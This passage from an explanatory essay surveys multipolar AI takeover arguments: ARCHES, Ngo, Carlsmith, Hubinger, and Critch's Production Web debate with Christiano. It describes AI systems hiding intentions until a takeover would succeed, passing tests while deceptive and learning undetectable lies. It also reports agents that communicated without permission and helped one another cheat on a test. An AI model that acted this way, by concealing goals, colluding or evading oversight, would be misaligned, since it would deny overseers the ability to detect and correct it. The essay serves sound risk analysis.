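| Direct | Uncoordinated development | One group's system acquires a missing ability from an algorithm that another group has published |
| Direct | Unrecognised prepotence | Developers do not realise how powerful a system is or will become |
| Direct | Unrecognised misalignment | Developers know that a system is unstoppable but wrongly think it is safe |
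| Direct | Involuntary deployment | Thieves steal a system, or it escapes |
| Direct | Voluntary deployment | Someone releases a system out of malice, indifference or confusion |
| Social | Unsafe races | Competing teams cut back on safety to finish first |
| Social | Economic displacement | Humans lose the bargaining power that their work gave them |
| Social | Human enfeeblement | People lose skills and judgement because machines do everything |
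| Social | Impaired discussion | False alarms, party politics or secrecy prevent sensible debate |

Bostrom's story is mostly about a team that fails to recognise that its AI is misaligned, after which the AI escapes. In uncoordinated development, no team is responsible for the dangerous system. Critch and Krueger compare this to carbon emissions, where each country follows its own interests and the combined result is dangerous.

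Economic displacement can end in the same way. Automated corporations might first take over finance and manufacturing, and later mining and forestry, until they can supply one another with everything they need. Humans would then have nothing to offer that the corporations want, and could not influence them through trade. The machine economy would be prepotent, although nobody had decided to make it so. Its demand for resources or its waste could make the Earth uninhabitable unless the leading corporations agreed to protect people for some reason other than profit.

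### Can a human keep a place among machines?

One of the research directions, human-compatible equilibria, deals with the beginning of this process. Critch and Krueger imagine Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. Her competitors hire firms that specialize in ranking highly in Google's search results. Alice remains free to publish whatever she likes, but in a series of sensible steps she lets such a firm choose her layout, then her headlines, and finally write everything for her.

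To study this mathematically, they use program equilibrium, in which two players each submit a computer program to act for them. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace their own after seeing the other's. The test is whether anybody wants to replace the agent altogether, rather than whether a player wants to change strategy, as in an ordinary equilibrium. The research problem is to model a human as a program and find roles in which nobody gains by substituting a machine.

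Speed and the quality of decisions are obvious obstacles, and trust may be another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate. Critch proved in 2019 that certain programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in this game, because each can prove that the other will. People have no source code to show, so they cannot prove in this way that they are trustworthy. An economy that runs on such proofs might therefore be very cooperative and still exclude them. Critch and Krueger warn that research on this kind of cooperation could also backfire, by helping developers build populations of AI systems that are stable with one another and bad for humans.

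Another research direction is to estimate how much computing power, data or other capacity a group would need to build prepotent AI, so that regulators know whom to inspect. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with "relative prepotence", in which one group's technology would let it dominate another group. They imagine a treaty that would forbid relative prepotence. They thus distinguish an advantage over rivals from prepotence itself, which is an advantage over humanity, whereas Bostrom's definition combines the two.

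### Cooperation as a skill

The last of the five publications, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, appeared in December 2020. Dafoe and colleagues, several of them at DeepMind, wrote it to establish the study of cooperation as a field within AI research. They thanked Bostrom and Critch for their advice. The field's first workshop took place that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

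"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020) describes a danger that people and machines will miss large shared gains, or come into conflict, because AI researchers have concentrated on systems that work alone or win games. It divides cooperation into four parts: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions that support the other three. One problem is how an AI system can cooperate with a partner it has never met. A system that has practised the card game Hanabi only with copies of itself may develop private signals and play very well with those copies, but fail with a human who doesn't know the signals.

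Cooperation can harm outsiders, as when companies fix prices at their customers' expense. A system that understands others well enough to help them may also understand how to deceive or coerce them. Drexler wanted AI systems to be bad at colluding with one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* therefore describes skills that society might want AI systems to have when negotiating peace but not when checking each other's work.

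### Could aligned AI solve the problem for us?

An obvious objection to much of this research is that safety researchers should work on alignment and leave cooperation to AI systems. If developers succeeded in aligning AI, everyone would have an extremely capable adviser that understood the bargaining game at least as well as any researcher did in 2020. These advisers could suggest a fair coin toss, write a treaty and check that everyone keeps to it.

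Critch and Krueger consider a related view, in which humans themselves coordinate once they have AI that serves its users well. Some history supports this view. In 1987, governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A loosely organised community of engineers also developed the protocols the internet runs on.

Critch and Krueger give two replies. The first is that technology can change faster than people learn to coordinate its use. For example, generals in the First World War used old tactics against machine guns, and in May 2010 competing automated trading programs contributed to a sudden crash on the American stock market. If half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster, science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution or struggles for power could also grow faster than anyone could control them.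 The second reply is that people can prepare without first settling which view is right. Predictions of failure are most useful if they lead people to prevent it, so Critch and Krueger recommend working on the problem before the world becomes unstable.

The bargaining game also suggests that an aligned adviser, because it serves its owner, should recommend committing if it concludes that the other side will probably yield. Better advice for both sides does not remove that incentive. A treaty would remove it, but somebody has to propose terms that both sides accept and can verify. Dafoe thought AI might help with this by mediating disputes, monitoring compliance without revealing secrets, and making commitments binding.

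The objection is therefore right about what aligned AI could do, but it is weaker on timing. The advisers would have to build these arrangements before the first serious collision, while their owners are still competing and perhaps handing decisions over to them. The objection also assumes that the advisers are aligned, and people with unreliable advisers would face both problems at once.

### What recent research has found

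By 2025 researchers could test parts of these agendas on language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI systems into three kinds: miscoordination, where systems with the same goal fail to coordinate; conflict, where systems with different goals fight; and collusion, where systems cooperate when people need them not to. The report also names seven factors that contribute to such failures, including commitment problems and selection pressures, which Clifton and Christiano had worried about earlier.

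Some experiments test whether more intelligent systems will cooperate better, as some hope. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which each player can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, and can spend its own resources to reward or punish others. Some ordinary language models sustained high levels of cooperation. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated much less and tended to benefit from others' contributions while contributing little themselves.

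In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that different companies' models played differently. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving. Successful strategies spread in such a tournament, so a ruthless model can displace a cooperative one even if nobody chose that outcome.

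Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, and small payoffs in a game are very different from the stakes in a disputed sea lane. Still, the results make it hard to assume that intelligence will by itself bring cooperation. Research in 2026 has moved towards systems that people use, such as the teams of AI agents that Rauba and colleagues analyse with principal-agent theory, but none of the work described here estimates the probability of a catastrophe.

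### Who holds the advantage when many systems interact

The agendas differ on who holds an advantage over whom. In Dafoe's, a government, a company or a misaligned AI may hold one over citizens, rivals or everyone. Structural risk and the bargaining game don't require anyone to have an advantage, since two equal sides can ruin each other. In ARCHES, prepotent AI has an advantage over humanity, whether or not it has one over rivals. It may be a single system or an entire machine economy.

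A dominant position can still come from a sudden jump, a long lead or, as in Christiano's story, ordinary delegation and competition. Humans can reverse the process before AI becomes prepotent if they manage to act together, but afterwards they can at most influence whether they survive. Much of the proposed research therefore concerns treaties, shared control and inspection.

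## AI systems as one group against humanity, 2020 to 2021

A machine economy can be prepotent in Critch and Krueger's sense even if its companies compete fiercely, because the definition covers all of them together. Two general statements of the case for AI risk, one from 2020 and one from 2021, group AI systems in much the same way. Both conclude that AI systems, however many there are, could end up in control of the future, and neither needs Bostrom's premise that one system gets ahead of all the others. But people, companies and states with much in common often fight each other, so treating many AI systems as one side against humans needs some explanation.

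### The second most powerful species

Richard Ngo's essay series *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) starts from what made humans dominant. Human intelligence allows people to coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. If people build machines that are better at these tasks and don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. Ngo calls this the second species argument, and divides it into four claims:

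- People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
- These systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour and some of the goals will grow in scope.
- By default, their goals will conflict with what humans want, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
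- The systems will gain control of humanity's future through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination.

The last claim plays the same role in Ngo's argument as the decisive strategic advantage did in Bostrom's. One system that leapt ahead of everyone would satisfy it, but so would many systems, none of which could defeat the rest. Ngo thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, but also on how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people restrict them in use, and how well humans cooperate.

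Ngo was most confident in the first claim. Assuming in each case that the earlier claims were true, he was next most confident in the last one, that intelligent agents with the wrong goals would win, and least confident that AI systems would pursue large-scale goals at all. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he admits that his arguments about goals may rely too much on treating machines like people. Humans succeeded partly because of a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and an AI system might be very intelligent without that drive.

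Ngo was also unconvinced by disaster scenarios without such agents. He grouped Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* with arguments about structural change, such as a shift in the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, and gave them little credence pending more thorough investigation. So he kept Bostrom's premise that AI agents would have bad goals and dropped only the requirement that one of them beat the others.

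The comparison between species is weaker evidence than it looks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did not steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. Carlsmith thought the comparison justified caution, and wrote a longer argument to determine how much caution was warranted.

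### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risk. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, they don't have to be better than humans at everything.

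Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and asked what would happen by 2070. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all the premises up to that point hold:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
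| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
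| The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit every premise, and he asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gave no new figures for the separate premises. Raising both of the 40% premises to 57% would be enough to double the original total, to 10.4%.

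Carlsmith illustrated the third premise with a story that shows why people would be tempted to use a machine that will turn on its owner. In the story, scientists breed chimpanzees more intelligent than humans. The animals don't care about helping people, but in exchange for food and entertainment they will design vaccines, find cures for cancer and plan election campaigns. Even if everyone suspects that the chimpanzees would seize power in some circumstances, a government facing a pandemic will want the vaccine, and a candidate who refuses their help will lose to one who accepts it. After enough such decisions, the chimpanzees will have influence all over the world and many opportunities to seize power in situations where nobody has tested their behavior.

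A trillion dollars is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Like Sotala's major strategic advantage, the fourth premise requires far less than world domination. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise only 40% because he thought people would more likely than not contain the problem even after damage on this scale.

Readers of the report disputed whether multiplying six numbers is a good way to estimate the risk. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that dividing the risk into premises may push estimates down, because it focuses on how a catastrophe could happen instead of how the world could reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares had a similar worry about treating catastrophe as something that requires several conditions to hold together. Suppose safety requires five successes, each with a 90% chance given the ones before. No single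 step looks especially dangerous, but the chance of safety is 59%, which leaves a 41% risk.

The example shows how the choice of list can affect an estimate, but not which list is right. Carlsmith knew that adding premises tends to lower the overall probability, and that people may fail to imagine how much the truth of one premise should change their view of the next. He therefore restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of things going well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent. He also thought his estimate might be too high, because the whole scenario felt to him like a very specific way for the future to go, and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

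### Disempowerment without a winner

Carlsmith noted that people often conflate several ideas about takeoff: fast progress, progress faster than past trends would suggest, progress concentrated in one project, AI speeding up AI research in general, and one system repeatedly improving itself. These can occur separately, as Kokotajlo had argued about speed and concentration. Carlsmith thought each could matter a great deal, but he assumed none of them because he believed serious risks could arise without any.

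He was concerned with whether nearly all humans would permanently lose power, to one AI system or to many. Chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans, he wrote, even though no single person or institution rules the world. He thought that if almost all of the most capable AI systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth, humans would be in a tenuous position regardless of how the takeoff had happened.

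By then some writers, including Tom Adamczewski and Ben Garfinkel, had suggested that the arguments for AI risk had shifted. Carlsmith saw some of this shift but thought the central idea had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their goals were wrong they might have reason to disempower humans. He did not think a sudden or concentrated takeoff had ever been essential. This describes his own argument fairly but fits Bostrom's less well, because Bostrom used the sudden takeoff to explain why nobody could stop the AI. Carlsmith has to explain this another way, and his fifth premise depends mostly on people failing to correct the problem in time.

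### What makes many systems one side

The words "in aggregate" in that premise could mean that AI systems act together, or only that they have a combined advantage over people. As an example of the second meaning, suppose three AI-run companies compete for the farmland in a valley. They never cooperate, and each would ruin the other two if it could. If each can outbid the farmers, the farmers will eventually own no land, and it will matter little to them which company has it.

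The farmers might notice while they still have enough votes to ban further sales. If the companies are still rivals, one may support the ban to stop the other two from growing, but if all three oppose it, the farmers will probably lose. AI systems can therefore displace humans without agreeing among themselves, but when humans resist, the result depends much more on whether the systems take the same side.

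Carlsmith wrote that many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe even if no single one did. He also thought copies of one system might coordinate and share information much better than human groups can, and he could imagine AI systems with fairly different goals cooperating against humans. He considered something close to Christiano's cascade possible too, which would require no communication between systems.

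### Copies and variants of one model

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a more specific reason for treating many systems as one party. His post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) argues that people had focused too much on the speed of a takeoff and too little on how similar its AI systems would be. He was most interested in whether they would have similar goals. Even in a slow takeoff involving many companies and governments, nearly all the systems could be well aligned, or nearly all badly aligned.

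Hubinger expected this mainly because training an advanced AI system costs much more than running it. If training costs $1 billion and running a copy costs $10,000 a year, the money needed to train a second system could instead run 100,000 copies of the first for a year. Most organisations would therefore buy or license an existing system and adapt it. A government that insisted on having its own would probably repeat the method that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. Developers would also use the first system, or the same techniques, to build its successors. Less careful groups might eventually build one too, but he thought the leading systems would be far ahead by then.

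Similarity between AI systems can make failure less common but much harder to survive. Suppose ten developers each have a 90% chance of producing an aligned system. If their chances are independent, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. In the other 65% of cases at least one system is badly aligned, nearly always alongside aligned ones. If all ten use the same model, every system is aligned 90% of the time, but in the remaining 10% every system is badly aligned and none is available to help humans against the others.

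Hubinger concluded that aligned and misaligned AI systems would rarely exist at the same time, and that the first advanced system matters enormously even if takeoff is slow. He also thought similar systems would cooperate easily. He therefore worried less than Clifton did about AI systems failing to bargain, and in his scenario the danger is that they cooperate against humanity.

In the discussion of *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a reader accepted that the algorithms would be similar but expected companies to train them further on very different data. An AI system for lawyers and one for factories might then differ in alignment as well as skill. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, this extra training mostly determines which task it does. Adapting the model to legal work would not change whether it was trying to do what people ask or pursuing some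 other goal.

The same reader noted that humans are also very similar to one another and still fail to cooperate. Even two identical systems can come into conflict if their preferences refer to themselves. For instance, two copies of one model may each want their own owner to win the same contract. Hubinger agreed that AI systems serving different people would have such preferences, though he expected them to be much more alike than humans are. His answer works better for the 90% case above, in which aligned systems bargain on behalf of their owners. It does not establish that badly aligned copies would cooperate, because copies that each want resources for themselves may compete even though they share the same code.

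In August 2026, METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate without permission. The incident shows that a large group of agents from one developer can start cooperating without being asked, but it provides little evidence about whether AI systems from rival companies would do the same. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one internal model accounted for most of the activity, and that the agents were mainly helping each other cheat on a test, not trying to take power from humans.

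### Could the first attempt succeed?

In Sotala's scenario, desperate AI systems attack early because a rival with different goals might act first. Copies that share a goal have no such reason to hurry, because any copy's success achieves that goal. Hubinger therefore expected no warning shot (an early failure alarming enough to make people act) if the first advanced system was deceptive and passed its tests. Its copies could all wait for the best moment and turn on humans together.

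The reader who had questioned Hubinger's view of training thought that this implicitly brought back a sudden jump. The AI systems as a group would have to go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a perfectly coordinated treacherous turn. The reader argued that any good reasons to expect one system's abilities to grow gradually should also apply to a group, so less competent systems would try to deceive people and get caught before then.

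Another participant in the discussion of *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* replied that the first takeover attempt could succeed without any jump in abilities if those abilities developed in a particular order. Suppose AI systems improve steadily for ten years. By the sixth year they are good at hiding their intentions and at judging whether a takeover would work, but they aren't strong enough to carry one out until the ninth. Until then they know that an attempt would fail, so they wait, and their first attempt succeeds.

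The sceptical reader asked why such systems would not deceive people for smaller gains in the meantime, for example by tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. The other participant thought a system would usually avoid this, because the executive would try to get the money back and shut the system down, but agreed that some such cases were plausible. The sceptic thought they should be the default expectation, since humans deceive each other for modest gains all the time.

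Steady progress therefore does not guarantee a warning, but the argument that there would be no warning at all holds only if almost every system judges its chances well and is patient enough to wait. If one system among thousands misjudged its chances, it could alert everybody. If the systems are copies of a single model, this is less likely when the model judges well and more likely when it doesn't, because the copies may all make the same mistake. Carlsmith expected a good number of warnings, but thought the period of open misbehaviour might be short, since a system that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting caught.

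Carlsmith also doubted that warnings would be enough. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they cannot detect. More capable systems will cause fewer visible failures whether or not they have better goals, which could persuade people that the problem is solved. Some companies or governments may carry on despite the warnings. Carlsmith compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote.

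### Rivals, defenders and neighbours

The opposing view is that AI systems would restrain one another. Systems with different goals would compete for the same computers, energy and money, so each would have a reason to stop the others from taking everything. Ngo had raised a version of this objection in a 2019 comment on Christiano's post. Carlsmith agreed that a power-seeking system would have to deal with other such systems as well as humans, who would by then have much better defences, including AI systems that behave as intended.

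Carlsmith also listed practical obstacles. An AI system may need laboratories and physical experiments to develop new technology, and factories for advanced computer chips cost billions of dollars. Such facilities are hard to hide. He noted that people have held back from technologies with clear advantages. Several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and governments and scientists have largely avoided human cloning. A frightening AI failure might lead to worldwide restrictions that seem politically impossible beforehand.

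This is a good reason to doubt that misaligned AI systems would automatically win, and Carlsmith's probabilities reflect it. But how well rival systems protect people depends on how much the systems differ, which is also why Drexler wanted diverse systems to guard against collusion. If Hubinger is right that most systems will share one origin, the defenders may have the same flaw as the attackers. Even if the systems differ, rivalry may not be enough. The three companies in the valley were rivals from the beginning, but the farmers still lost their land because none of the companies stood to gain from protecting them.

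Bostrom's book opens with a fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant, which will probably end badly for the sparrows. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* responds that species can relate to each other in many other ways. In mutualism, for instance, each provides something the other needs. An AI system that depended on human workers or institutions might therefore do better by trading with people than by fighting them. But such a relationship might not survive the economic displacement that Critch and Krueger described.

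Carlsmith briefly considered a case in which an AI system has made so many copies of itself that people could remove them only by shutting down the internet, and they might agree to share power instead. He thought that the situation would already be dire by then, and that a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power later. He wrote that sharing power with AI might be the right choice, especially if AI systems turn out to deserve moral concern, but he worried that humans would be forced into it before they understood what was at stake.

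Later versions of the argument also do not assume that a single AI system wins. *Summary*, an EA Forum post about Carlsmith's later essay *Existential risk from power-seeking AI*, describes the danger as AI systems "collectively disempowering humanity". In the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith reduced the second species argument to one premise, that advanced AI would be like a more powerful species, and the conclusion that this is scary. He called the logic "very far from airtight" but still found it the quickest way to explain the concern.

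*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) instead breaks Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test a claim like this on existing models. It is much harder to test whether many different systems seeking power would together permanently disempower humanity, because no experiment can reproduce the economy, governments and defences those systems would face.

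### The group's advantage over humanity

In both Ngo's and Carlsmith's arguments, AI systems as a group gain an advantage over humanity. One system may also have an advantage over its rivals, but neither argument's conclusion depends on that. The systems gain their advantage over humanity because people find them useful and give them more to do, and because they come to surpass humans in science, strategy and coordination. In Hubinger's scenario, the systems also share their flaws, so a world with many separate owners may still have only one kind of AI system to rely on.

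Humans can reverse the process as long as they can detect failures, agree on a response, and get help from trustworthy AI systems. Carlsmith thought they would probably succeed even after a trillion dollars of damage. Their prospects are worse if the systems are all alike, because people could then have hundreds of suppliers and still be unable to replace a dangerous system with a safe one.

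## Critch's Production Web and Christiano's rival account, 2021

Hubinger expected AI systems to behave as one group because they would share the same flaws. Andrew Critch gave a different reason why many systems might together displace humans: the companies and countries that use them can't stop competing without losing to their rivals. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted on 31 March 2021, tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Paul Christiano, who had been working on a similar story, thought Critch had the cause wrong. Their argument in the comments is one of the most detailed discussions of whether a world of many AI systems creates a danger of its own.

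### From management software to extinction

Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that is good at both language and planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a company's accounts, work and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them and even settle quarrels between employees. Companies that keep their human managers work more slowly and fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry adopt the software, and some replace their chief executives with it.

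The most automated companies also negotiate the fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, property firms and utilities, as well as a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form the production web, a network of companies that can meet all its own needs. One of the companies develops software that can do an engineer's job, including improving the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have no human workers left, having paid them generously to leave.

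For a while people have little to complain about, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave no records that regulators can follow. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Suing the companies is hopeless, because the legal test is whether consumers are worse off, and they are better off than ever.

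Eventually everybody agrees that the companies are pursuing goals that humans will not survive. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere, provide for people's basic needs, and are too well defended for anyone to shut down. The companies no longer have to please humans, so they do less and less for them. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until the last humans die.

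### The same ending with a different cast

In Critch's second version, the first program to spread writes code, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on the companies' spending and how it will benefit society. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom. The stricter countries have to relax their rules too or lose importance. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

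All three versions end in extinction, and Critch uses them to explain the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert on the forum), who helped with the concept, explains that in such cases an observer learns more from roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, than from the behaviour of particular firms.

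A robust process usually has a control loop, which is feedback that corrects it after a disturbance. With a thermostat, for example, if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and the room stays about as warm. In the Production Web, the feedback is competition. Suppose ten of 100 equally sized companies refuse to automate and grow by 5% a year, while the others automate and grow by 20%. After 20 years, the ten have less than 1% of the market. If a campaign persuades 50 companies to refuse, they still end up with only about 6%. A rule that reduced the difference in growth rates would therefore achieve much more than persuading individual companies.

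Critch therefore distinguishes two ways to intervene. People can try to give every AI system strong preferences against harming or sidelining humans, or they can reduce the competitive pressure and help companies cooperate. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary. He also thinks some robust processes are good, such as a proposed market in which private regulators would compete to find better ways to control AI.

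The flash war is a much shorter story about the same idea. Two countries each build an AI system that watches the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, one malfunctions, and everybody dies. In the other, human officers make the final decision, but the faulty system misinforms them and they follow their public instructions to retaliate. The officers make no difference because they have the same role as the machine. More reliable sensors would help, but the two countries would still be relying on threats to annihilate each other. Critch suspects that a slow war would be less likely to cause extinction because peacemakers would have more chances to step in.

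### Three rivals and a truce

Critch also tells a faster version of the economic story. A fictional company releases free software for creating automated organisations that find business deals and take a share of the profits. Within two months there are dozens of these organisations. They buy computing power, do their own AI research, and run anonymous news sites that publish true information chosen to make companies more willing to deal with them. They also give away houses, cars and yachts, partly to discourage homeowners from supporting regulation. At the start of the second year, they persuade every nuclear power to disarm, with armed drones visiting some of the leaders.

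Three of the organisations then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces five others a day until it runs out of materials. Without that limit, one factory would become about ten million in nine days. One organisation expands faster than the other two, but the three divide the planet and the space above it into sectors to avoid a conflict, and each fortifies its own.

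Bostrom argues that a lead at this stage should let one project disable its competitors. In Critch's story, the leader prefers a truce, and humans still lose everything. Critch doesn't rule out one dominant AI covering the Earth with factories, but he thinks this is more likely to happen with several AIs, because competition would favour whichever organisations produce fastest. He assumes the truce for the story and gives no reason why it would hold.

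### Where the idea came from

Critch credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the term "ascended economy", which Alexander used in 2016 for a network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops respecting their values. A reader added that in one of the routes in Sotala's 2018 chapter, AI systems also trade with one another and slowly gain control of society. The post reminded another reader of Philip K. Dick's 1955 story *Autofac*, about automatic factories that won't stop producing. Critch had not read the story but added a mention of it to his post.

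Critch mainly adds to these the claim that the outcome depends little on which job, company or country goes first. A later reviewer, who asked everyone they mentored in AI safety to study the post, still doubted an assumption in nearly all its stories, that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient method available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time if they are big enough, and customers sometimes rebel. This weakens the control loop but doesn't remove it. In the example of the 100 companies, a smaller difference in growth rates would give people more years to respond, and the story depends on their having too few.

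### Why would the owners lose out?

Christiano's main objection was that competition explains why companies automate but not why they would stop serving their owners. He argued that a company whose AI does what its shareholders want can also automate completely, trade with other companies and produce as cheaply as they do. Its shareholders can then spend the profits however they like. If food and oxygen become scarce, the company should work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity. Christiano also asked why a well-aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would not explain the danger to the board.

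Vanessa Kosoy had made a similar point. The management assistants in the story are not aligned with their users, so it looked to her like an ordinary alignment failure that happens to involve many systems. Critch's own description supports her, since nobody has aligned these systems with their owners' goals. He writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, shaped by training for productive business practices.

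One reader questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, exploiting customers who also own its shares, or ruining a competitor in which its shareholders have also invested. Alignment with the share price is therefore different from alignment with the shareholders. The examples are reasons to expect trouble from alignment with the share price, but Christiano had asked about alignment with the shareholders.

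Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its mistakes. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the executive to act without them. It may even warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but the boards fail to negotiate an agreement, partly because competition law restricts such agreements. On Critch's account, the AI follows its instructions, and the failure is in the bargaining between humans.

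Christiano considered this system a textbook case of misalignment, not a slight one, because it kept its owner satisfied from day to day while moving further and further from what the owner really wanted. If an AI takes someone's property and refuses to return it, he argued, daily meetings only contain the problem. He agreed that an aligned AI could still be bad at bargaining, but he thought the risk in Critch's story came from systems that had the knowledge to serve their owners better but were not motivated to.

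Another reader suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different kinds of meeting. If a small team can bring the AI back on course in a couple of days, the AI has not drifted far, and the difficulty is persuading busy companies to spare the time. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the directors never had much control. The reader guessed that Critch had the easy kind in mind, and that Christiano expected the meetings to become harder as the systems became more capable. Governments could solve the problem in Critch's version by requiring every company to hold the meetings, but in Christiano's version, companies that held every required meeting might still fail.

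### Multiplying small errors

Critch used arithmetic to explain why he would not treat "very nearly aligned" as "aligned". One multiplied by itself a million times is still one, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. This is the chance that an economy gets all of a million decisions right if each has a 99.99% chance of being right.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If one rule produces all the decisions, and there is a 0.01% chance that the rule is wrong, the chance that every decision is right stays at 99.99%. Even if the errors are independent, a million decisions would include about a hundred errors on average, and these would be catastrophic only if at least one was very harmful and could not be undone.

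The numbers can also describe gradual drift, in which each decision loses 0.01% of whatever alignment the company has left. If nobody corrects the drift, the company retains 37% of its alignment after 10,000 decisions and practically none after a million. If the directors meet the AI after every 1,000 decisions and repair half of the accumulated loss, alignment never falls below about 83%. If they meet it only after every 10,000 decisions, alignment eventually falls to about 23% before each meeting.

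Critch's figure is a fair warning against rounding up, but it cannot establish that small errors will ruin the world, because that depends on how often people correct them and how well the corrections work. His account of the boards matters more to the argument. It gives a reason to expect corrections to become rarer, and Christiano's later story gives a reason to expect them to work less well.

### The price of keeping human values

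Critch also worried that organisations with no purpose except acquiring more resources would outcompete those that care about other things, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He argued that people who care about human flourishing can invest too, and that keeping humans safe and comfortable would take only a small part of a rapidly growing economy.

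Christiano gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income and spends the rest on human ends, while the average investor saves 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, their wealth grows about 6,900 times, so their share falls by slightly less than a third. Christiano added that taxes already move much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and that war could change the shares much faster than saving.

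Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run. He was more concerned about the early years of competition, and described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group arises within A that cares only about efficiency and builds fully automated companies. The group grows too gradually to alarm anyone into negotiating, but it eventually makes A strong enough to threaten B. B responds by allowing a similar group. The two groups work well together because they want the same thing, and they eventually leave both cultures behind.

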